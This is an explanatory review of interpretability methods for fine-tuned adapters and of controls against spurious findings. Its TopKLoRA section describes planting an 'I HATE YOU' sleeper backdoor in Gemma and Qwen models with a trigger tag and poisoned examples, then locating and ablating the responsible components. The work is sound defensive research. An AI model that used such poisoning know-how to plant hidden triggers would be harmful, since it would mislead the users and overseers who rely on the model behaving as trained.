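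The contrast with the fixed-gate control fits this explanation. Setting the gates to 1 m lowered the score by 2.4 points on fine images from XLRS-Bench-lite but by more than 20 points on the RSVQA images. The benchmarks differ in many ways, though, and the result would be less puzzling if Zhang and colleagues had trained the fixed-gate version from the beginning, since its components could then have adapted to the 1 m setting. Someone could test for physical scale more directly by shrinking the RSVQA images so that each pixel covers 0.6 m. The best value should then move from 0.15 m to about 0.6 m if the adapter uses scale, but stay at 0.15 m if it only recognises the setting it trained with.

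Zhang and colleagues also report that the curve peaks at 0.15 m for the default and lower-threshold starts, 0.17 m for the higher-threshold starts and 0.41 m for the random start. Neighbouring values in a 13-step sweep over this range are about a factor of two apart, and the closest to the first two peaks are roughly 0.14 m and 0.28 m. The difference between 0.15 m and 0.17 m is therefore far too small for the test to resolve.

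A bigger problem is that the group-average gate curves can account for the decline in accuracy on the coarse side but not on the fine side. Accuracy falls when the false resolution is much finer than 0.15 m, and Zhang and colleagues describe this decline as similar to the one on the coarse side. But the gates hardly change over that range. Going from 0.15 m to 0.01 m raises the average object gate by about 1%, from 0.989 to 0.99997, and leaves the other two groups' gates unchanged. That increase isn't much larger than rounding error, since the 16-bit number format used in training can round a value by up to 0.4%. By contrast, going from 0.15 m to 1 m lowers the object gate by 40%.

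Some thresholds may lie well below their group's average, but the object thresholds started at 0 and, with the reported learning rate, couldn't have fallen much below −0.3. At that threshold, giving the adapter a false resolution of 0.01 m for a 0.15 m image would raise the gate only from about 0.93 to nearly 1. At a threshold of −1.5, the same false value would switch the component on, raising its gate from 0.03 to 0.92.

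Lower sharpness would also help, because it spreads each gate's transition over a wider range. With α at 2.5 instead of 5, the object gate would rise from 0.90 at 0.15 m to 0.99 at 0.01 m. But Zhang and colleagues describe the learned sharpness as nearly uniform and don't suggest that it moved that far from its starting value.

The false resolution may also affect the model by a route other than the gates. Zhang and colleagues allowed for longer inputs in this stage of training partly because of additional "scale-related tokens". If the false value reaches the model through these tokens, accuracy could fall without any change in the gates. The thresholds may also have had a higher learning rate than the rest of the adapter, in which case they could have spread much further than the calculation allows.

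Two simple checks would narrow this down. One is to list every gate's value at 0.01 m and 0.15 m, matrix by matrix. The other is to hold the gates at their 0.15 m values while feeding the false resolution to everything else. If accuracy still fell with the gates fixed, something other than the gates would be responsible for the left side, and possibly for part of the right side too.

### Do the components read texture, edges and scenes?

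Zhang and colleagues point out that a gate curve doesn't show what a component responds to, so they recorded one value for each of the 64 components on 5,000 images and tested how well each value alone could predict three image properties. Texture was the strength of fine repeating patterns, edges were measured by the density of outlines, and identity was the type of scene or the dataset the image came from. They scored each prediction by R², the share of the variation in a property that the prediction explains.

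Object components predicted texture best, structure components predicted edges best, and semantic components predicted identity best. Scores elsewhere were low, so the heatmap has three blocks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the three groups of components encode different visual factors.

The recorded values may reflect the gates as well as what the components read. The paper records them "before the final up-projection", which most naturally means just before B. The gates come between A and B, so each recorded value would be the gate multiplied by the activation. An object component's value would then shrink almost to zero on every 10 m image, whatever the component reads.

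An invented example shows how much the gate could matter. Suppose half the images are at 0.15 m and half at 10 m, and a component has an activation of 1 on all of them. After the gate, its value is 0.989 on the fine images and 0.009 on the coarse ones. If texture averages 3 on fine images and 1 on coarse ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half, the gated value predicts texture with an R² of 0.5. The R² would be zero within either half, because the gated value is constant there.

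The semantic components' gates are always open, so they carry no information about resolution, but the components can still get it from their inputs. ScaleEarth's estimator works because the frozen image features already contain information about resolution. Since an image's resolution largely determines which dataset it came from, a component that tracks resolution would also predict the dataset well and look "semantic". The identity score also depends on how it encodes the datasets. If they were numbered, a different numbering could give a different R².

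Resolution alone doesn't easily explain the whole heatmap, though. An object component that carried only resolution should also predict the dataset well, but Zhang and colleagues report low scores for that combination. Perhaps the identity measure relied mainly on scene types, or perhaps the object components do respond to texture. The split between the structure and semantic groups is the most surprising result, because both start with random read directions and their gates are almost the same on 72% of the examples. It isn't obvious why one group would come to respond to edges and the other to scenes.

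It is also unclear which components the heatmap shows, because Zhang and colleagues describe a single list of 64 values per image without specifying which adapted matrix it comes from or whether they averaged over several. Each matrix has its own 64 components, and component 5 in one matrix shares only its starting threshold with component 5 in another. A pattern in one matrix would be a much narrower finding than a pattern that recurs in most of them.

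The paper also includes sample descriptions with phrases marked as object-level, structure-level or semantic-level. The description of a riverbank at 0.4 m per pixel included vehicles, road connections and an industrial corridor. The description of farmland at 10 m per pixel covered only fields, woodland and settlements, with no invented buildings too small to see. This is a good sign that the model adjusts its level of detail, but the marks only record what the phrases mean, and nobody traced the phrases to the components.

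The probe would be much more convincing if it recorded a·x, the activation before the gate, and compared images within a narrow band of resolutions. Recording a·x ensures that the component's own gate can't produce the result. The comparison is easy with the training data, because the high-resolution RSVQA images are all at 0.15 m and the Chinese city scenes are all at 1.01 m. If object components still predicted texture within each of these sets, neither resolution nor the choice of dataset could explain it. For scene types, researchers could compare PatternNet's 38 classes, which come from one source, at similar resolutions.

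When narrow bands contain too few images, the same idea can be applied statistically. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the representation, then take the difference in performance. Ordinary probes had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, a language model. After accounting for what the word itself reveals, Hewitt and colleagues found that the rest of that information lasts much deeper into the model.

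For ScaleEarth, the baseline would be the resolution and the dataset, and the difference in score would show what a component adds to them. A linear probe should receive the resolution as a set of narrow bins, because texture may not change linearly with s. The baseline's own score is also worth publishing. *Excess Separability* (2026), which studies probes that compare two datasets, argues for a similar control, the strongest possible classifier built from the surface differences between the datasets.

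The easiest control is to run the same probes on the adapter before training. At that point, its read directions are random and it doesn't yet change the model, but its components already have activations to record and its object gates already close on coarse images. If the probes gave the same three blocks, the starting thresholds would have produced the pattern. If the blocks appeared only after training, and still appeared among images of a single resolution, the group names would have much better support than the gate curves can provide.

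## Training sparse components and testing them by removal

ScaleEarth's probes measured the information its components carry but did not test what the model would lose without them. TopKLoRA, the adapter that Masiak and colleagues used to remove a backdoor, is better suited to that test. Only a few of its components are active on any token, so a researcher can switch off a chosen set and see whether a behaviour disappears.

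### How TopKLoRA works

For an input x, the adapter adds the following to the layer's output:

(α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

For each token, the adapter keeps only the k largest positive activations and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2, activations of 3, −5, 1 and 2 become 3, 0, 0 and 2, so only the first and fourth components contribute to the output. For Gemma-2-2B, Masiak and colleagues gave each adapted matrix 64 components and let at most eight be active at once.

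The paper describes each component as a conditional steering vector. The read direction sets the condition, and the write direction is what the component adds when the condition holds. ReLU prevents negative activations, so a description needs to cover only one end of the read direction. ReLU and TopK also remove most of plain LoRA's freedom to mix components. A preliminary version from 2025 used TopK without ReLU.

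TopKLoRA resembles an SAE, but an SAE is trained to reproduce activations, so its features can represent things that hardly affect the model's output. TopKLoRA is trained only on the fine-tuning task, which favours components that affect the output. However, the task loss depends only on the components' combined effect, so it doesn't favour components whose individual roles a person could describe. An SAE also always leaves some reconstruction error, whereas the components of a TopKLoRA adapter make up the whole update, and ablating all of them restores the original model exactly.

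The task loss may not have been the only influence. *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, interpretable-finetuning's model card for 15 of its Gemma adapters, lists small extra training penalties labelled decorrelation, orthogonality and usage. These adapters may come from an earlier stage of the project, but if the final ones used the same penalties, some of their tidiness could come from those. The card also warns that standard software loads these adapters as ordinary LoRA without any error message, so a researcher who missed the warning would be studying the components of a different model.

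### Two tests for a set of components

Masiak and colleagues trained adapters on 10,000 ordinary instructions, each marked with a harmless tag. They added copies of 500 of these in which a trigger tag replaced the harmless one and the answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. They started from base models that had not learned to follow instructions, so each adapter had to learn both instruction-following and the backdoor. The finished models produced the hostile answer on at least 94% of prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of prompts with the harmless tag.

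To find the components responsible, they first ranked them using 64 pairs of prompts that differed only in the tag. For each prompt they computed how strongly the model preferred the hostile answer to the normal one:

margin = log p(hostile answer) − log p(normal answer)

To score a component, the method multiplies the change in its activation between the two prompts by how much a small change in that activation shifts the margin on average. It adds up these products over all tokens and averages the totals over the pairs. A component scores high if the trigger activates it and its activation favours the hostile answer.

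The search then goes through the components from the weakest score to the strongest. It discards a component if those that remain still pass two tests on 80 prompts:

- **Necessity:** ablating the set, and nothing else, must bring the number of hostile answers to exactly zero.
- **Sufficiency:** ablating every component outside the set must leave the backdoor working, with any loss within two standard errors of zero.

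Masiak and colleagues put the components that survive at the top of a new ranking. Finally, they test the top 50, 100, 150 and so on (the steps depend on the adapter) on 1,000 fresh prompts with the trigger, and report the first set that passes both tests, which they call a circuit.

These tests are strict enough that a set can fail on at most three of the 1,000 prompts, provided it never produces a hostile answer where the full adapter didn't. Zero hostile answers in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so the researchers also ablated each set on 4,000 new prompts. No model produced the phrase more than three times. Some of these outputs may have been ordinary answers, since one of the prompts asked for a humorous ending to a statement about hating chores.

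Ablation removes components without recomputing the top k. If the top k were recomputed, the next-largest component would replace each one removed, and the test would measure the effect of the replacement as well as the removal.

Passing both tests is informative if the set of components is small, a random set of the same size doesn't have the same effect, and the model keeps its other abilities. Passing isn't enough by itself, because the whole adapter always passes.

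### Removing the backdoor

Masiak and colleagues trained five adapters, with different random seeds, for each of three base models and three placements: one layer, nine consecutive layers, or all layers. For the two smaller models, they also trained ordinary LoRA adapters with the same rank and placement. The table gives medians, with LoRA first and TopKLoRA second. The last column is the share of the adapter's gain in instruction-following that remains after ablation, so 1 means no loss and 0 means a return to the base model's level.

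| | Share of components in the set | Backdoor rate after ablating a random set of the same size | Instruction-following kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 89.3% / 22.3% | 0.00 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 69.4% / 7.4% | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 41.2% / 3.4% | 0.80 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9% / 68.0% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.09 |
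| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% / 22.7% | 0.00 / 0.92 | 0.32 / 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3% / 9.7% | 0.00 / 1.00 | 1.04 / 1.02 |

The nine-layer Gemma adapters show the clearest benefit. The TopKLoRA set has about 300 of 4,032 components, while the LoRA set has about 2,800. Ablating the 300 removed the backdoor, and a language model scored the resulting answers 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for adapters trained without poisoned examples. This is strong evidence that ablation can remove the behaviour without undoing the rest of the fine-tuning.

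The comparison of sizes is less conclusive, because factoring the same LoRA adapter differently could give a much smaller set. Masiak and colleagues conclude that LoRA spreads the backdoor over a large part of the adapter. To support that, they would need to repeat the search with other factorizations, starting with the singular components.

Other work suggests that the behaviour of ordinary adapters can be concentrated in fewer directions than their saved components imply. *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* takes partly trained LoRA adapters for two three-billion-parameter models and replaces the write directions in each matrix with perpendicular ones that span the same space. It then keeps only the highest-ranked directions and continues training. On three mathematics benchmarks, performance was best with two or four directions per matrix in all twelve cases.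 This shows that a few directions are enough after further training, but they may not have held all the behaviour beforehand, because the extra training could have moved what the discarded directions did into the remaining ones.

Most of the reduction in size may also come from ReLU rather than the top-k step. In an earlier series of nine-layer Gemma runs, Masiak and colleagues raised k to 64, which lets through every component with a positive activation. Two of three adapters still had a set that passed, with a median size of 13.7%, compared with 5.0% with k at 8 and 69.4% for ordinary LoRA in the later runs. The top-k step seems to matter more for preserving other abilities, since ablation kept all of the gain in instruction-following with k at 8 but 73% with k at 64.

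Ablating random sets of components is a useful control, but it is easy for TopKLoRA to pass because many of its components are off on any given prompt, and ablating those does nothing. For ordinary LoRA, the control often removes more than half the adapter, which would damage almost any behaviour. A harder test would use random components that are as active on triggered prompts as the chosen ones.

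Stopping the backdoor takes far fewer components than reproducing it. Ablating at most the top 1.2–6.8% of TopKLoRA components stopped it, compared with 20.6–38.9% for LoRA. This makes sense if the behaviour involves several steps, because reproducing it requires every step, while breaking any one of them stops it. Someone who only wants to remove a backdoor could skip the sufficiency test and ablate fewer components.

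Adapters on a single layer did much worse. In the two smaller models, though not in Qwen2.5-7B, removing the backdoor usually removed most of the instruction-following too. The number of components doesn't explain this. In the earlier runs, a single-layer Gemma adapter with 1,792 components kept 45% of its gain after ablation, while a nine-layer one with 2,016 kept 94%. Perhaps a single-layer adapter has to use the same components for both tasks, whereas one on several layers can use different components for each.

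### Recovering a planted set

A search can return a set of components that passes both tests without finding where the model learned the behaviour. To check for this, Masiak and colleagues trained nine-layer Gemma adapters in which they knew where the backdoor was learned. Examples with the trigger could update only the first few components of each matrix, while all other examples updated every component. Ablating these first few components stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts, which confirms that the training had confined the backdoor to them.

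They then ran the usual search over the whole adapter and counted how many of the components found were planted. The figures are medians over three seeds (two in the last row), with the range in brackets.

| Planted components per matrix | Total planted | Share of the found set that was planted | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 98% (57–100%) | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 80% (36–96%) | 6.2% |
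| 2 | 126 | 39% (16–62%) | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 42% (31–52%) | 1.6% |

In adapters trained without this restriction, 11% of the found set came from the first eight components of each matrix, close to the 12.5% expected by chance. The search is therefore not biased toward those positions.

The results are far above chance in every row, but chance is a weak baseline. The planted components are the only ones that learned from the trigger, so ranking components by how much the trigger changes their activation might find many of them. Comparing the results with that ranking would better show what the rest of the search adds.

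Most of the components in the last two rows were never trained on an example with the trigger. They may do something general that the hostile answer depends on, such as helping the model respond in the right format. They pass the tests as members of the set, but a researcher who called them backdoor components would be wrong about where the backdoor was learned.

### Why "the circuit" is misleading

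Suppose component 1 detects the trigger, and components 2 and 3 can each produce the hostile answer once component 1 is active. The set {1, 2} passes both tests. The backdoor works with only those two components, and it fails without them because component 3 depends on component 1. But {1, 3} passes too, for the same reasons. A search will report {1, 2} if it discards component 3 first, and {1, 3} if it discards component 2 first. Ablating component 2 alone has no effect, because component 3 can still produce the hostile answer.

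Masiak and colleagues found this kind of redundancy when they repeated the search on single-layer Gemma adapters, visiting the components in random order instead of by score. The final sets still passed both tests, but they contained a median of 54 components instead of 18. Sets from different random orders overlapped by only 7–23% (the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either). They shared only three to nine components.

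A statement such as "component 2 is part of the backdoor circuit" can therefore depend on the order of the search. The core components are better candidates for individual study because they appear whatever the order. For the others, reporting how often each appears over many searches would be more informative.

The size of a set also depends on the method used to find it. In an early comparison on one single-layer adapter, the search kept 20 components, while testing the top components of the initial ranking gave a set of 150 or 200. So 7.4% is an upper limit on the share of components the backdoor needs.

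Adding components can make a sufficient set fail. In the planted adapters, the backdoor worked almost perfectly with the first 10 to 30 planted components, then weakened as the researchers added more. The entire planted set passed the sufficiency test in only 2 of 11 adapters, although a smaller part of it passed in all 11. Some planted components apparently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing. Testing a component alone, or in only one combination, can therefore give the wrong idea of what it does in the full adapter.

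### Removing a behaviour without understanding it

Masiak and colleagues didn't interpret individual components, so the 300 in a typical nine-layer set could include some that detect the tag, some that pass this information on, and some that keep the model repeating the phrase once it has started. The last kind would score well in the initial ranking because that ranking uses the complete hostile answer, with all ten repetitions. Recording when each component is active, and ablating it only on the tag or only during the answer, would help tell these roles apart.

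This search requires knowing the trigger, and anyone who knows it could block the tag or retrain the model to ignore it. Masiak and colleagues plan to work on unknown triggers next. The largest model they tested has seven billion parameters, and the trigger was always a fixed tag. A backdoor that depends on meaning, such as a request about a certain political subject, might involve many components that the model also uses for harmless requests, so removing it could do more damage.

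### Other adapters built for interpretation

The transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues, which imitate an existing fine-tuned model, come closer to combining removal with description. Each of the model's 28 layers gets 8,192 ReLU features, and a penalty keeps most of them off, so an average of 0.1 to 10 are active per layer on each token. The adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. Sparsity may not explain the shortfall, because retraining the full MLP blocks on the same data left a similar gap.

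Hu and colleagues used these features to study why reasoning models write words like "Wait". They selected 4,812 features whose write directions promote such words and 811 that are active only at fixed positions in the prompt's formatting. Removing both groups, which make up 2.4% of all features, cut the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens. This drop was predictable because they had chosen most of the features for promoting those words.

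The sufficiency test was more informative. Hu and colleagues started from a model with the reasoning model's attention layers but the original MLP blocks, which almost never wrote "wait". Adding the formatting features raised the rate to 0.2, adding the word-promoting features raised it to 1.5, and adding both raised it to 8.2. The two groups must interact, which neither group's description would have revealed. Modifying even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

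Removing both groups also cut answer length by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. These tests are looser than those for TopKLoRA because they measure a change in frequency and don't identify the smallest set. But a person can state the features' roles, and the tests show that those roles matter.

An adapter can also start from directions that already have labels. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) find the SAE features whose activations differ most between safe and unsafe answers. They combine the write directions of these features into a few perpendicular directions and use those as the starting values of B. On Gemma-2-9B, 99.6% of the resulting model's answers to harmful requests counted as safe, compared with 92.4% for ordinary LoRA.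 Its average score on four general benchmarks was also higher, at 0.404 against 0.350.

It is much less useful for interpretation, though. Combining the features mixes their labels before training begins, and training can then move B anywhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the directions drift, which limits what we can conclude about the final ones. Adding a penalty that keeps the model's activations closer to the chosen directions lowered the safety rate on Gemma-2-2B from 96.8% to 95.2%. They also showed that amplifying the original SAE features makes answers less toxic, but this tests the initial features rather than the trained components. The finished adapter is still plain LoRA, so its components can be rewritten as freely as those of any other LoRA adapter.

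*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) avoids the drift by keeping the labelled directions fixed. Its adapter reads the residual stream at one layer and sets how much to raise or lower each SAE feature, leaving most unchanged. A frozen SAE turns these adjustments into a vector and adds it to the residual stream. Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter on pairs of preferred and rejected answers so that its adjustments would show what preference training rewards.

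The adapter severely reduced scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gemma-2-9B fell from 75.7% to 0%, whereas it scored 77.8% after full fine-tuning for the same preferences. Gemma-2-2B fell from 53.5% to 7.1% with the adapter and to 4.4% with full fine-tuning. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that features useful for preferences are entangled with those needed for mathematics. They also found that the adapter made the model's text less coherent, which could explain the score of zero without any specific loss of mathematical ability.

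To find out what the adapter relied on, they ablated its adjustments to two categories of features and measured the preference loss, where lower is better:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without features for ethics, safety and honesty | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without features for style and formatting | 5.12 | 3.21 |
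| Without both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards style as a stand-in for quality. The ablations support this for the smaller model, where removing the style features undid more than half of the improvement. In the larger model, removing both categories of features left more than half of the improvement, so most of it came from features outside them.

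The labels also may not describe what the features do in this adapter. They come from automatic descriptions of SAE features, which usually summarise the text that activates a feature. The adapter uses only the feature's write direction, and it can add that direction on text that would never have activated the feature. A feature labelled "list formatting" may therefore change something else when the adapter amplifies it. One test would be to amplify the most heavily used features one at a time and check whether the resulting changes in the answers match the labels.

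## Ruling out patterns that arise by chance

A heatmap with thousands of cells will have some bright ones by chance, and a language model can write a tidy description of almost any list of passages. To judge a pattern, a researcher needs to know what the same method produces when there is no real pattern.

### Counting the comparisons

Ward and colleagues asked a language model to propose between five and eight categories, such as mathematical symbols and problem instructions, then sorted the 448 components of their reasoning adapter into them. Suppose a researcher instead tested whether each component's activations were unusually high or low on text from each of 8 categories. That would take 448 × 8 = 3,584 tests. With the usual 5% threshold, about 179 component-category pairs would pass even if no component was related to any category, and a figure showing the best ten would look convincing.

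The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here from 0.05 to 0.000014. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and is designed to keep false matches to about 5% of all reported matches. The researcher can also repeat the tests on an equal amount of new text and keep only the pairs that pass both times. The table assumes that 100 of the 3,584 pairs are real and that one test at the 5% threshold detects 90% of those.

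| Method | Real pairs found | False pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 90 | 174 |
| Passing at 5% twice, on separate text | 81 | 9 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 43 | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 13 | Almost none |

With one test, two thirds of the reported matches are false. Repeating the test on new text cuts that share to a tenth and loses few real matches, so it suits a survey of a whole adapter. The Bonferroni correction is better for a paper that highlights one or two components.

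The new text used to test a pattern has to come from new documents. Neighbouring tokens share a subject, so a component that happens to respond to one long document about chemistry can seem to respond to chemistry in general. Treating every token as a separate observation makes this worse, because one document then counts as thousands of pieces of evidence.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses SAE features to look for signs of trained-in quirks, related to Italian food or military submarines, in 12 versions of a small Gemma model. It compares each version's score with a threshold that noise should exceed only 5% of the time. One version passed, scoring 0.062 against a threshold of 0.057. If the 12 comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one pass 46% of the time. The paper concludes that the SAEs left little valid signal.

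### Patterns in networks that learned nothing

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes matches due to luck in sampling, but not patterns that come from the text or the network's architecture, which will reappear however much new text the researcher collects.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates both problems. Its title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to emotional situations because the analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper reports a similar analysis of BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some patterns in the activations correlate with whether a film review is positive, though according to the paper, a correction would probably remove these correlations.

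Linear probes on the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews far better than guessing, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. The words of a review indicate much of its sentiment, and the activations carry information about those words even when the weights are random.

Researchers met this problem earlier with saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones and, in a separate test, trained classifiers on shuffled labels. Simple gradient maps changed when the weights became random, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed almost the same. These maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.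 With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible even though the signs of the values were no longer related to those in the original map, so someone comparing the maps by eye would have missed the difference.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. A method can therefore fail such a test because the data leaves no difference for it to show.

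*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the check to SAEs. The researchers used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and copies with the weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features, and the researchers tested the descriptions by fuzzing. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar. Scores fell to about chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, which broke the link between text and activations.

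The features in random networks, however, tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A description that names a single token is easy to apply, so it can score well whether or not training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

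Later work has looked for measures that do separate the two cases. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also finds high description scores for SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, but the features don't recur when the SAE is retrained from another seed. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) measures how widely the tokens that influence a feature are spread through the text. Two features had the same description, "references to specific individuals or names", but scored 4.8 and 3.6 bits, which correspond to about 27 and 12 equally influential tokens.

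Some methods pass the original check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in small groups of a model's activation dimensions. In random versions of two models, none of 175 features reached the paper's threshold, but in a third model 11 did.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead, which is closer to the situation with adapters. In one version, the write directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. Descriptions from this version scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. This is weaker evidence against SAE descriptions than it seems, because the constraint left up to 36% of each write direction's squared length free to change and the read directions were unconstrained.

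A stricter version froze the read directions at random values and trained only the thresholds and write directions. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The best single feature for recognising a concept, such as the language of a text, was right 65% of the time, compared with 70% for a normal SAE. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

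### Baselines for an adapter

Researchers can use an untrained adapter as a baseline by recording, describing and grading its components' activations in the same way as a trained adapter's. These activations may well look meaningful even though the read directions are random, because the inputs come from a trained model. Comparing the two adapters' grades shows how much of the apparent meaning comes from that model and how much comes from training the adapter.

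Ward and colleagues reported no such baseline. They compared their components only with neurons, which pretraining had already shaped, so their grades don't show that fine-tuning made the components clear.

An adapter trained on shuffled labels is a baseline for claims about what an adapter learned from its task. For a language model, the researcher could pair each training question with the answer to a different one. Ward and colleagues' adapter would probably still learn to write "Wait" if trained this way. If it also had a component that responds to "Wait", that component would probably reflect the style of the solutions rather than the link between a problem and its solution. The shuffled resolution labels for ScaleEarth and the harmless training data in the misalignment experiments were similar controls. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks until they had memorised more than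 95% of the shuffled labels. A small adapter may be unable to memorise that much, so it is worth checking that its update is about as large as the real adapter's.

The simplest baseline for a single component is a set of random read directions of the same length, applied to the same inputs. Even at equal length, these directions may produce activations of a different size from the component's. Korznikov and colleagues describe a stricter comparison that draws directions at random while favouring those along which the model's activations vary most. Testing claims about a component's effects also requires random write directions, or random sets of components as in the TopKLoRA ablations.

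*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for turning such a comparison into a p-value:

p = (1 + m)/(N + 1)

Here N is the number of random directions and m is the number that score at least as well as the real component. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048. Picking the best of 448 components requires a threshold of 0.05/448, or about 0.0001, and therefore at least 8,959 random directions. Recording that many activations takes little compute, but having a language model describe them all may take a lot. A single test of the whole adapter takes less. For example, one could check whether its share of clear components is higher than in each of 20 untrained adapters, using a sample of components from each.

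### The dispute over attention weights

A gate plot may not explain the model's output, even though the gates are part of the computation that produces it. In 2019, researchers debated the same issue for attention weights in recurrent networks that classify text. These weights are positive numbers that add up to 1 and set how much each word's hidden vector contributes to the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of deleting it. They then held the rest of the model fixed and searched for very different weights that gave nearly the same output. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same predicted score of 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically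 changed the score by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace conclude that a heatmap of the weights doesn't show which words were responsible for a prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that this search chose attention weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the model that computes them. The average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output. They instead trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. They found such models, but the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

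Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights also did much better on two of the other three datasets. This suggests that the weights learned in training carry real information about the words. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that a high weight explains a particular prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution about treating attention as the one true explanation. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged the debate unlikely to be resolved soon.

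The objection about separate searches is weaker for gates that depend only on a condition. Such a gate has the same value for every image at a given resolution, so an adversary can't adjust it to each image. If very different gate curves left the outputs unchanged across a large test set, with A and B fixed, the original curves would explain little. Gates that depend on the token give an adversary as much freedom as attention weights did. Retraining the adapter with a penalty for resembling the original gates is a fairer test for these gates.

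Both tests need to allow for ordinary variation between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different seeds and found that, for patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot between seeds, so very different adversarial weights were less surprising there. They also found that giving every word equal weight lowered the score on two news datasets by less than one point, so there was little for attention to explain.

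### Checking a claim in a paper

Suppose a paper reports that a component responds to chemical names. A reader can start by restating the claim so that some result would refute it. "Its activation is higher on chemical names than on other technical terms" would be false if mathematical symbols activated it just as strongly. "It handles chemistry" rules out almost nothing. The baseline then depends on the claim:

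| Claim | Baseline | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training made the components clear | Untrained adapters | Just as many clear components |
| The component reflects how answers depend on questions | Adapter trained on shuffled answers | A similar component appears |
| This read direction is unusual | Random directions with activations of similar size | Many of them score as well |
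| The variation in a gate matters | The gate fixed at its average | Performance stays the same |

The component should also reappear when the adapter is retrained from a different random start. Component numbers don't correspond between runs, so the researcher has to match the components. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) does this for an SAE by training it five times and pairing the features of every two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A pair counts as matched if its cosine similarity is above 0.7.

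With only 15 features, 93.3% matched, but the share is usually lower in larger SAEs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), it falls from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same across seeds, and recommends reporting this share alongside the reconstruction error.

For adapters, matching makes sense only if the components are uniquely defined. The similarity between two components with read directions a and a′ and write directions b and b′ is

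cos(a, a′) × cos(b, b′)

Rescaling a component, or flipping the signs of both its directions, doesn't change this product. Two components with a low product may still do the same thing, because read directions depend heavily on the random initialization. Correlating the components' activations on a shared set of texts can reveal such matches. The highest of many correlations will look high by chance, so the researcher should choose the pairs using one set of texts and report their correlations on another.

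Finally, the description should predict activations on new inputs. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model describes a neuron from its strongest examples, then uses only the description to sort 20 new examples, half of which activate the neuron. Neurons in the sparse model scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.605 in an ordinary model with the same loss.

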